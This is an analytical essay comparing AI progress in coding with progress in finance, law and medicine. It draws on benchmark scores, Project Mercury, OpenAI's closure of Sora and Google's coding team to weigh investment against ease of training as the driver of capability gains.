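Robotaxis appear to have brought in much less revenue per dollar invested than AI coding tools. Claude Code reached an annual revenue run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026, a year after its release. Waymo was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026. At a guessed average fare of $20, that is $520 million a year, about a fifth as much. Anthropic had spent roughly $10 billion of investors' money on all its work by the time it filed to sell shares, judging by what it had raised and what it had left. If Waymo spent the same over its seventeen years, which would be surprisingly little, coding has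 produced about five times the sales per dollar invested. General Motors spent a similar amount on Cruise and ended up with no robotaxi service.

The factor of five could easily be several times too high or too low. Coding models learned from public programs that Anthropic didn't pay anyone to write, and Anthropic also benefited from other companies' research. Waymo has to buy a car before it can sell more rides, whereas Anthropic can run another copy of its model.

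Sales also don't reflect progress made before a product becomes usable. A coding model that fixes half of all bugs is worth paying for, because a programmer can throw away the bad fixes. A driverless car that went from needing human help every 10 miles to every 10,000 would be a thousand times more reliable, but it still couldn't safely carry passengers without a driver. Driverless cars may therefore have improved a great deal while investors were losing patience. There is fairly good evidence that investment produced fewer sales in driving than in coding, but nobody has shown that it produced smaller gains in ability.

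### Choosing failures after the fact

Famous disappointments are a biased sample. Anyone who looks for expensive fields that went badly will find some, and can then blame each failure on slow attempts or missing data. That search leaves out fields that succeeded despite the same handicaps.

Industrial robots have been a success. Five million were working worldwide in 2025, and companies installed more than 600,000 that year, according to Market Business News. Robots are slow and expensive to train in factories too, but manufacturers could arrange for the same part to arrive in the same place every time. They spent part of their money on making the robots' work easier, which is much harder to do in a home kitchen.

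BMW's trial of Figure's humanoids was an intermediate case. Over ten months in 2025, the robots placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour, with extra barriers to protect people. This suggests that if trainability is the main limit, humanoids should become reliable in factories well before they do in homes, even if companies invest just as much in household robots.

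A fairer study would list every field that had attracted, say, $1 billion by a certain date, rate in advance how easy it was to train AI in each, and then follow them all for ten years. The researchers would also have to decide in advance when to judge success, because driverless cars would count as a failure in the fifth year and possibly as a success in the tenth.

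## What happened when labs turned to finance, law and medicine?

Since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have invested in finance, law and medicine. These professions have wealthy customers, but the labs gave them much less early attention than they gave coding. If investment drives progress, models should have improved faster at this work once the spending began.

### What the labs bought and built

The best-documented purchase is Project Mercury. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were helping to train OpenAI's models. For $150 an hour, they wrote instructions and built the matching financial models, which are spreadsheets bankers use to calculate, for example, a company's value after a merger. OpenAI wanted one spreadsheet a week from each contractor. A reviewer commented on it, and the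 contractor fixed any problems before it went into OpenAI's systems. The spreadsheets had to follow industry conventions, including margin widths and italics for percentages.

At that pace, a hundred bankers would produce about 5,000 spreadsheets a year. DeepSeek trained one model on nearly 25,000 coding tasks drawn from public code, so Mercury was probably small compared with training sets for coding, though it covered a much narrower range of work.

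In July 2026 OpenAI also advertised a staff job for a banker, paying $185,000 to $205,000 a year. According to News Anyway's *OpenAI Investment Banking Hire Signals a Push Into Enterprise Finance* (2026), the job was to define what good AI-assisted banking work looks like and to help evaluate future models.

The labs' products give a rough timetable for the push:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI publishes HealthBench, a medical test that 262 doctors helped to write |
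| July 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude for Financial Services |
| October 2025 | Bloomberg reports on Project Mercury, and Anthropic launches Claude for Life Sciences |
| January 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health, and Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic adds legal tools to Cowork |
| March 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 along with tools for financial analysis |
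| May 2026 | Anthropic announces ten agents for financial services |
| September 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Financial Services |
| November 2026 | OpenAI reports results for Astra for Law, a version of its best model for lawyers |

OpenAI's March tools let people use ChatGPT inside Excel and connect it to financial data companies such as FactSet, according to ThinkAdvisor's *OpenAI releases new financial services tools rivaling Anthropic* (2026).

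A launch date is weak evidence of when a lab began training. *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) explains that OpenAI's partners, Morgan Stanley and Evercore, had the most trouble getting reliable data and producing good documents. Much of the product therefore consists of built-in data and templates, and OpenAI said it would train its models on that data later. A bank might find the product far more useful than ordinary ChatGPT even if the underlying model hadn't improved. Mercor's chief executive said in June 2025 that labs increasingly wanted doctors, lawyers and bankers, so mid-2025 is a reasonable starting date for the push, although some spending must have come earlier.

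### What each explanation predicts

If models were weak at professional work mainly because labs hadn't invested in it, scores should have risen faster after mid-2025 than before. The gains should also include judgement, such as deciding whether a merger makes sense or whether to settle a lawsuit.

If trainability is the main limit, the gains should be largest where a computer can check the work. Suppose a banker uses a 10 per cent discount rate to value a company that will produce $100 million of cash next year. If the cash grows by 2 per cent a year forever, the company is worth $100 million/(0.10 − 0.02), or $1.25 billion. If it grows by 4 per cent, the company is worth $1.67 billion. A program can check the arithmetic and compare the $100 million with the source documents, but both valuations would pass. Raising the growth rate from 2 to 4 per cent increases the valuation by a third,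 and choosing between the two rates takes judgement.

The two predictions overlap somewhat, because a lab can pay experts to write scoring guides for tasks that require judgement. Slow progress on those tasks would then suggest that the guides are a poor substitute for automatic checks, or that labs haven't bought enough of them.

### How researchers test professional work

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine industries. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's, and the model's score is the share of comparisons in which they judge its work at least as good. In one task described in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, investment bankers compared two reports on the competitors in last-mile delivery.

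*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Mercor's APEX as a test of tasks from investment banking, consulting, law and medicine. GPT-5 scored highest on the first version, with 64.2 per cent. Mercor's later test, APEX-Agents, has models work through files and applications as a junior banker, consultant or corporate lawyer would, and the best model at its launch scored only 24 per cent.

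HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote a scoring guide for each one, and a language model applies it. Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark contains 537 questions that a financial analyst might answer from companies' official filings.

| Test | Who built it and what they sell | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI, AI models | 41% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
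| Finance Agent | Vals AI, testing of AI models | 47% (o3, April 2025) | 61% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor, expert data | 24% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 34% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| HealthBench | OpenAI, AI models | 32% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 60% (o3, April 2025) |

Most of these builders have an interest in the results. OpenAI benefits when its models score well. Mercor benefits when models score badly on tasks its contractors could help teach, and when they improve after labs buy its data.

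*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, made up of 240 freelance projects that took people a median of 11.5 hours. Trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety built the test with Scale AI, which sells training data. The test concentrates on work such as design, marketing and video production, so it is weak evidence about finance, law and medicine.

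Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, created Agents' Last Exam from projects that more than 250 experts had already completed. A computer scores almost everything. The work usually has to pass a basic check first, such as whether a file opens, and scores zero if it fails. In June 2026 the best combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully completed 24 per cent of the public tasks. No combination completed more than 2.6 per cent of the hardest ones.

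Agents' Last Exam is a useful check on the trainability explanation because computers can score its tasks in every field. Two leading models scored roughly 55 to 85 per cent in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50 to 55 per cent in business and law, and under 25 per cent in education. Easy scoring evidently isn't enough to make models equally good in every field. Sun and colleagues think training partly explains the differences, since models get much more practice at work close to coding. But the education tasks may be harder, and a task that a script can score may still be expensive to train on if each attempt takes hours.

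### Did progress speed up?

GDPval is the best test of this because OpenAI also ran it on GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024, well before the push, and scored 13.7 per cent. GPT-5, released fifteen months later, scored 40.6 per cent, and GPT-5.4, released seven months after that, scored 83 per cent.

These gains are easier to compare as odds, the chance of matching the expert divided by the chance of falling short. The odds rose from 0.16 to 0.68 in the first period, or about 10 per cent a month, and to 4.9 in the second, or about 32 per cent a month. Progress was therefore roughly three times as fast after mid-2025, as expected under the investment explanation.

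Coding improved only slightly faster. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, so the odds of solving a task grew by about 38 per cent a month. The comparison with GDPval is rough, because GDPval also covers software developers and the two tests use different kinds of graders. Still, these figures don't clearly show the large gap in speed that people usually assume.

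General improvement could explain much of the acceleration in GDPval scores. METR found that after October 2025, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before across many benchmarks, including some outside the professions Anthropic was targeting. OpenAI's models may have sped up similarly. If so, the push into professional work would account for only the rest of the threefold increase.

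Scores kept rising in 2026. The top Elo rating on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, an independent version of the test that compares models with each other, rose from 1667 in mid-March to 1890 by early June. If the scale stayed fixed, that 223-point lead means evaluators would prefer the newer model's work about 78 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 allow a comparison between fields, with the same two models in each:

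| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Tasks in business software | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional projects | 53.6% | 59.3% | 5.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | Doctors' work | 60.5% | 63.4% | 2.9 |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at the command line | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
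| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Coding | 47.5% | 53.3% | 5.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |

Coding gains ranged from 1.4 to over 20 points, and gains in other work covered about the same range. Comparing only Terminal-Bench with HealthBench Professional suggests that coding improved faster than other work, while comparing only AutomationBench with DeepSWE suggests the opposite.

OpenAI's figures for Agents' Last Exam are also far higher than the 24 per cent from June, probably mostly because of different scoring. OpenAI's figures probably include partial credit. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 averaged about 42 per cent in June, judging by its results on the three levels of difficulty.

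The software around a model can affect how much a new version appears to improve. In Codex, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 24 per cent, a gain of about 17 points. In OpenClaw, an agent program that isn't tied to one lab, the same models completed 20.5 and 21.1 per cent, a gain of less than one point.

### Spillover, late tests and polished slides

Models might have improved at professional work without any investment in it, either because gains in coding carried over or because labs were making better models generally. Zhu found that the economic benchmarks didn't form a separate group, even after he removed the general trend of improvement over time. They probably would have if investment in professional work had raised those skills much more than others. But one of his four economic benchmarks was Terminal-Bench, which is close to coding, so a gain confined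 to finance or law might not have shown up.

Many of the tests also appeared too late to measure how models performed before the labs invested. Mercor released APEX-Agents in January 2026 and the Berkeley team released Agents' Last Exam that June, when the investment had already been going on for months. Researchers can run older models on the new tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but an older model may fail because it can't use the software, even if it knows enough accounting to do the task.

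Graders can also mistake a polished document for a good one. The contractors on Project Mercury learned to format percentages correctly, and OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional work, including how to follow a company's templates. Some of this polish is valuable, since a bank can't send a client a messy presentation. But Nick Turley, an OpenAI vice president quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI targets work of Wall Street junior bankers*, acknowledged that it is much easier to make slides look good than to get them to make sense.

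A detailed scoring guide doesn't fully solve this. Mazeika and colleagues found in early trials that work could satisfy the items in a guide and still fall below professional standards, so they had people judge each project as a whole instead. Long answers also have more chances to satisfy an item, which is presumably why OpenAI adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for length.

### Finance: fast gains in spreadsheets

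Finance offers the best evidence that buying expert work helped. OpenAI has an internal test of how well models make the spreadsheets that a junior investment banker might build. GPT-5.1 scored 59.1 per cent in November 2025. According to Circlo, GPT-5.2 scored 68.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 87.3 per cent. GPT-5.4 came only four months after GPT-5.1. The bankers in Project Mercury, which Bloomberg had reported on in October 2025, were producing the same kind of work that the test measures, so they very likely helped.

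But financial spreadsheets are also unusually similar to code. They consist of formulas that a computer can run, and a program can check whether the totals agree. Some of the gain could therefore have come from improvements in coding, and all of it was in a part of finance where fast progress would be expected because the work is easy to train models on.

Models seem to have improved more slowly at finding and interpreting documents. On Vals AI's Finance Agent, the odds of a correct answer grew by about 6 per cent a month between April 2025 and February 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, still answered only 62.5 per cent of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The test is based on real spreadsheets and reports, and one question was how much California's Medicaid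 programme had spent on medical transport.

Presentations improved too. Model ML, which sells AI tools to financial firms, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 80.88 for creating slides, up from 72.25 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the score was for how the slides looked.

None of these tests isolates financial judgement, such as whether 4 per cent growth is a sensible assumption. The nearest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who examined the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed across all fields. About three-quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the work or choosing a poor approach, rather than from carrying it out badly. In finance, investment probably sped up progress on the parts of the work that software can check, but there is little evidence that it improved judgement.

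### Law: a large lead on one test

Legal scores don't show a clear change after mid-2025. The best LegalBench score is now too close to the maximum to show any acceleration, and Legal Research Bench scores date only from July 2026, so they can't be compared with an earlier period.

To pass a task on Harvey LAB-AA, a model must use facts from several documents to produce legal work that meets every requirement. It scores zero if it invents a citation or makes another serious factual error. In its latest results, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and that Astra for Law did better still. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was only 5.5 points ahead.

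A lead concentrated in law would fit with OpenAI having invested more in legal work than Anthropic had, but all-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences. If a task has 20 independent requirements, a model that meets each one 95 per cent of the time will pass 36 per cent of such tasks, while a model that meets each one 98.5 per cent of the time will pass 74 per cent. Partial credit would put them only 3.5 points apart. Harvey, the company behind the test, sells legal AI and uses OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reported these scores itself.

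Most evidence from legal practice concerns invented cases. In 2024 Stanford researchers tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found false information in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected more than a thousand court cases in which someone relied on material invented by AI. His total can't show whether models are improving, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI, and many of the people who submitted invented material had no lawyer.

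If trainability determines which capabilities advance, invented citations should be among the first legal errors to disappear, because a computer can look up whether a case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument is much harder. Counting both kinds of error in the same set of filings, year by year, would be a good test. Without such a count, the legal evidence is too weak to favour either explanation.

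### Medicine: most of the gain came early

OpenAI's models improved greatly at HealthBench, a medical test, before the company had a health product. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16 per cent, GPT-4o 32 per cent and o3, released in April 2025, 60 per cent. OpenAI must have spent something on medicine by then, since it was already paying doctors to write the test. But o3 was a general reasoning model, and better reasoning is a simpler explanation for a jump this large than spending on medicine.

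Progress after the health products arrived looks slower. GPT-6 Astra gained only 2.9 points on HealthBench Professional, and Anthropic's score fell from 60.9 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 58.1 per cent for Fable 5.1, while its Terminal-Bench score rose from 44.5 to 55.8. The fall may not be real, because OpenAI ran the medical tests on Anthropic's models and used an older Claude model for questions that Fable 5.1 refused. The early gains were measured on the original HealthBench, which is a different test, so comparing them directly with the later ones is risky.

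The sharpest contrast is within science. GPT-6 Astra improved from 22.4 to 64.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench Science, where a model does scientific work at a computer's command line, but gained 0.4 points on LifeSciBench and 1.9 points on OpenAI's internal test of medicinal chemistry. This difference would be expected if trainability drives progress, since a computer can run and check much of the command-line work.

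Trials in clinics instead measure whether a model helps the people who use it. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians with an assistant based on GPT-4o made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it, but there was no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. GPT-4o was a general model that predated the labs' push into medicine, so the benefit didn't depend on that investment.

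In an Oxford trial with 1,298 members of the public, models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used their usual methods. Those consulting the models often left out important symptoms or misread the advice. A lab might fix this by training models to ask better questions, but the training would require real patients or convincing simulations of them.

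HealthBench also scores answers by whether doctors approve of them, not by whether the treatments work, which was one of the problems with Watson for Oncology. So far, the evidence in medicine suggests that general improvement and trainability explain progress better than targeted investment does.

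## What happens to capabilities when a lab changes its priorities?

Anthropic concentrated on code for years, while OpenAI and Google abruptly shifted their focus to it in the spring of 2026. If investment explains why coding is ahead of other capabilities, Anthropic's models should have had an unusual mix of strengths, and OpenAI's and Google's models should have gained on their rivals' in coding after the shift.

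### How Anthropic's models differ from the rest

Anthropic has sold far fewer kinds of product than OpenAI and has deliberately avoided audio, image and video generation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. In late 2025, a researcher at Epoch AI found a pattern in benchmark scores that seemed to reflect these choices.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum gave similar positive weights to tests of science, mathematics and programming, so it roughly measures how good a model is at everything. It accounted for about half of the variation. The second sum captures differences that remain after general capability, and these were its largest weights:

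| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predict how objects in a picture will move | −0.28 |
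| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |

If all the scores are on one scale with an average of 0, a model that is one unit above average on the four agent tests and one unit below on the other three gets a total of 2.36 (1.47 + 0.89). A model that is one unit above average on all seven gets 0.58 (1.47 − 0.89). The total is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest totals were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5.

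The effect is small. Epoch AI compared the components with ones computed from random numbers and called the second borderline significant. The researcher also had to estimate each missing score from the five most similar models. Estimates for Claude models probably came mostly from other Claude models, which would make Claude models look more alike than they are. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from different years inflates such figures, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

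Programming itself wasn't Claude's distinctive strength either. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had an ordinary weight in the first component and wasn't among the large weights in the second. Other labs were also training heavily on code by then, which may be why programming didn't set Claude apart.

The researcher describes two possible worlds. In one, a single ability underlies everything a model does, and a lab can only improve that ability. In the other, abilities are separate, and models improve at everything because customers want everything and labs pay for each improvement. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The researcher takes Claude's unexceptional mathematical ability as slight evidence for the second world, since Anthropic's work on agents hadn't carried over to mathematics.

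That seems a fair reading of the 2025 scores, but the weakness in mathematics didn't last. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 could solve most of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. Anthropic may have begun to invest in mathematics, or general improvement may have been enough. Video generation is a simpler case, because Anthropic didn't pursue it and training on code didn't enable Claude to generate video.

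### OpenAI drops its "side quests"

In 2025 OpenAI launched the video app Sora, a web browser and shopping features for ChatGPT while developing a hardware device. Chief executive Sam Altman compared this to betting on a series of start-ups. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, told staff that they had to avoid being distracted by "side quests" and concentrate on productivity, especially for businesses. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, current and former employees said that OpenAI had often moved computing power between teams at short notice.

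Sora was briefly the most popular app in Apple's App Store after its launch in September 2025, but its usage then stopped growing. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the app. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) reports that Altman told staff the company would shut down every product that used its video models and wouldn't put video into ChatGPT. Some employees had been surprised at how much OpenAI was spending on Sora when demand seemed weak. OpenAI kept the research team, and Investor.bg's *OpenAI спира видео генератора Sora*, based on a Bloomberg report, says the team would go on simulating the physical world to help develop robots.

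OpenAI gave up a planned $1 billion investment from Disney and moved scarce computing power to products it expected businesses to buy. This is unusually clear evidence that expected demand changes what a lab works on, which is the first step in the investment explanation. It is harder to establish whether those products then improved faster than they would have anyway.

By early June, there was no sign that OpenAI had gained on Anthropic since deciding to put business work first. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists scores on one version of an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI rose 3.4 points, from 56.8 with GPT-5.4, released in the month of the decision, to 60.2 with GPT-5.5. Anthropic rose 4.1 points, from 57.3 with Claude Opus 4.7 to 61.4 with Opus 4.8. OpenAI also trailed at business work. In an independent version of GDPval in June, Artificial Analysis (2026)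 rated Opus 4.8 at 1638 and GPT-5.5 at 1531, which means that judges would prefer the Claude model's work about 65 per cent of the time.

Three months was probably too soon to expect a difference. GPT-5.5 was the first release built on "Spud", which SemiAnalysis describes as OpenAI's first scale-up since GPT-4.5 of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to imitate text. Altman told staff on the day Sora ended that Spud would be ready within weeks, so OpenAI must have already done most of the pre-training. GPT-5.5 therefore reflects a larger model rather than the change of strategy that came with closing Sora.

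GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is a better test. Artificial Analysis gave it 59.1 per cent on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 39.9 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also completed 41.6 per cent of the business workflows in AutomationBench-AA without breaking a rule, while Fable 5.1 completed 32.1 per cent. Six months after the change, OpenAI led Anthropic on both benchmarks. Its lead on Terminal-Bench lasted less than a month, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached 64 per cent by the end of September.

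The fields left out of OpenAI's new strategy provide limited evidence. OpenAI stopped selling video generation, so there was no later product to compare with the old one. Mathematics wasn't part of the strategy as Simo described it, yet OpenAI's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose steeply from GPT-5.4 Pro to Astra, partly because of corrections to the test. The rise would be strong evidence against the investment explanation if the announcement had been a reliable guide to spending. But OpenAI also wanted to automate research and used a great deal of computing power on mathematics, so what a lab tells its staff about products can evidently differ from what it trains its models to do.

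### What the plan to revive Sora involves

In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI might bring the model back. xAI and Google had continued working on video in the meantime.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), OpenAI was negotiating over Sora with a start-up founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research lead Bill Peebles and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The start-up wanted to customise the model and sell software to film-makers. OpenAI wasn't planning to relaunch Sora itself. Xataka's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* reports that the two sides hadn't agreed a deal, but that OpenAI would receive a stake in the result. It also reports that AI video apps, especially Chinese ones, had taken off since March.

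OpenAI's interest in video fell when demand looked weak and recovered when demand looked strong, which fits the idea that labs follow the market. The renewed interest doesn't show that OpenAI was putting its own researchers or computing power back into video.

The closure could still provide a useful comparison. If OpenAI left the model unchanged after March, film editors could compare its clips with clips from competitors' models made in March and in October, without knowing which model made each clip. If they preferred the competitors' clips 50 per cent of the time for March and 80 per cent of the time for October, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much seven more months of work on video had improved the competitors' models.

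### Google's coding team

How Google's model ranked before the company changed its priorities depends on the test. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported in February 2026 that the model led the index with 57 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 53, and ranked first in agentic coding. *Gemini Takes the Lead* notes that the same model was only seventh in coding on Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The model also scored 40 per cent on business tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

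Google's researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better. By April Google had formed a team under Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run pre-training for Gemini, to work on long programming tasks such as writing new software from scratch. Co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in a memo that Google had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* adds that Brin saw better coding as a step towards AI that can improve itself, so Google had a research motive as well as a commercial one.

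By August Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because internal tests showed it still lagged in areas such as coding. Two people familiar with the work told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that coding had received too few resources. They blamed a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders. On 5 August Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom colleagues considered more attuned to commercial needs, took over Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis, who became its chair.

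The delayed model, Gemini 4 Argon, appeared on 30 September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares it with Google's February model and with GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | About 4% | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence Index | 30 | 53 | 53 |
| Accuracy on factual questions | 55% | 50% | 63% |

The rise from 4 to 57 per cent is large, but Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a hard test that came out long after the February model, and other labs' models from that time might have done almost as badly. The index also became harder between February and September, so the same Gemini model's score fell from 57 to 30.

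Google does not appear to have improved faster than every other lab overall. In February, its best model led Anthropic's by four points and OpenAI's by six. In September, Argon and Astra were level. OpenAI therefore gained more than Google over those seven months, unless the older models would rank quite differently on the newer tests.

In coding alone, Google more likely caught up than lost ground, but the February results conflict. One put Gemini first in agentic coding, which would make Argon's fourth place on Terminal-Bench a decline. The Arena votes and Google's own researchers suggested that Gemini was behind, and Artificial Analysis also describes long agent tasks as a historical weakness of Gemini. Running the February rivals, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would largely settle the question.

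Argon's clearest leads were outside coding. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that, by Google's own figures, Argon beat Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on only two of four coding benchmarks but was far ahead on knowledge work. It scored 78 per cent on AutomationBench-AA, seven points more than any other model. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* reports that it also led the Vals Index, which covers finance, law and tax as well as coding, with 68.9 per cent to Claude Opus 5.5's 67.0 per cent. A coding team alone is a poor explanation for this pattern. Training on long programming tasks may have helped with long office tasks, or Google may have invested in both.

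Some of Argon's five-point drop in accuracy on factual questions probably consists of lucky guesses it no longer makes, so the drop may not mean that Google neglected knowledge in favour of coding. Argon is more cautious than its rivals. Out of 100 questions, it answers 50 correctly and about 7 wrongly, and declines most of the rest, while Astra answers 63 correctly and about 19 wrongly.

Google's models kept improving in the autumn. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released widely in November, scored 65.2 per cent on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 64.1 per cent. Google had gained about eight points since September and OpenAI about five. The test has only 66 tasks, so those gains amount to roughly five more tasks for Google and three more for OpenAI. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of both, with 67.2 per cent.

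This convergence makes it hard to measure what Google's reorganisation achieved. SemiAnalysis observed in spring 2026 that every week for three months, at least one major lab had released a model built for coding, and its examples include Gemini 3.1 Pro and an earlier Kimi. Google's model from before the reorganisation was already built for coding, and its rivals were investing in coding throughout. If every lab spends more on coding, comparing the labs will hide much of the effect of that spending.

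Google probably gained more on long coding tasks than its rivals did over the same months, though how much more is unknown. OpenAI's gain exceeded Anthropic's for a few weeks at most.

### More users, same model

Sora stagnated within months of topping the App Store, although nobody suggested that its videos had become worse. OpenAI's agent mode, which operated a web browser, reportedly lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for. Neither decline in use shows whether the underlying capability improved or got worse.

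Google's internal figures are limited evidence that its model improved. The Decoder reports that Google ranks teams by how much they use its coding tool Jetski, and that Brin required every Gemini engineer to use agents for complex tasks. Use would have risen under those rules even if the model had stayed the same. Google also says that Argon increased the code that agents submitted by more than 35 per cent and reduced rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change, by nearly a third. The fall in rollbacks is better evidence of quality than the rise in submissions, but the figure is Google's own and doesn't show how a competitor's model would have done.

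### Conditional predictions

The predictions in the table assume that one lab moves a large part of its training budget and research staff to a new priority, and that its rivals don't.

| New priority | Should gain on rivals | Should fall behind rivals | Would count against the investment explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflows | Spreadsheets and office software within 6 to 12 months, and professional judgement within two years | Video, voice and research-level mathematics | Business scores rise no faster than rivals' after a year |
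| Consumer products | Images, video and voice within 6 to 12 months, and everyday advice within two years | Long coding tasks | Coding keeps pace with labs that still put it first |
| Research automation | Training code and experiments within 6 months, and choosing good research questions within two years | Law, medicine and consumer features | Engineering improves but research judgement doesn't, despite heavy spending on it |

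The shorter periods are based on the recent cases. Argon appeared about five months after reports of Google's coding team, and Astra about six months after OpenAI changed its strategy. A model released within three months of a change will mostly reflect earlier decisions. The two-year periods are guesses, based on how much longer it takes to write and check tasks that require judgement.

The comparison has to remove both the gains that all labs made and the gains that the lab made across all tasks. Suppose a lab that turned to business workflows goes from 40 to 60 per cent on a business test while its rivals go from 40 to 50. The lab's odds of success grow 2.25-fold and its rivals' grow 1.5-fold, so the ratio of their growth is 1.5. On a coding test, the lab goes from 50 to 55 per cent and its rivals from 50 to 60, which gives a ratio of 0.81. Dividing 1.5 by 0.81 gives a shift of about 1.8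 towards business work. A figure close to 1 would mean that the new priority had left the lab's mix of capabilities roughly unchanged.

Tests with hidden tasks would be best for measuring how capabilities change when a lab's priorities do, since a lab that wants good business scores might otherwise train on the test. The 657 tasks in AutomationBench-AA are private and cover finance, marketing, sales and customer support. Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indices for fields such as medicine, engineering and economics. Its engineering index includes agentic coding, so forecasters would have to remove that part before using the index to see whether engineering ability had changed separately from coding ability.

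If trainability matters more than investment, the field a lab favours should pull ahead only where a computer can check the work. The strongest evidence against the investment explanation would be a lab that spent heavily on everyday advice for two years, according to an auditor's figures, but whose advice improved no faster than other labs' and whose coding fell no further behind.
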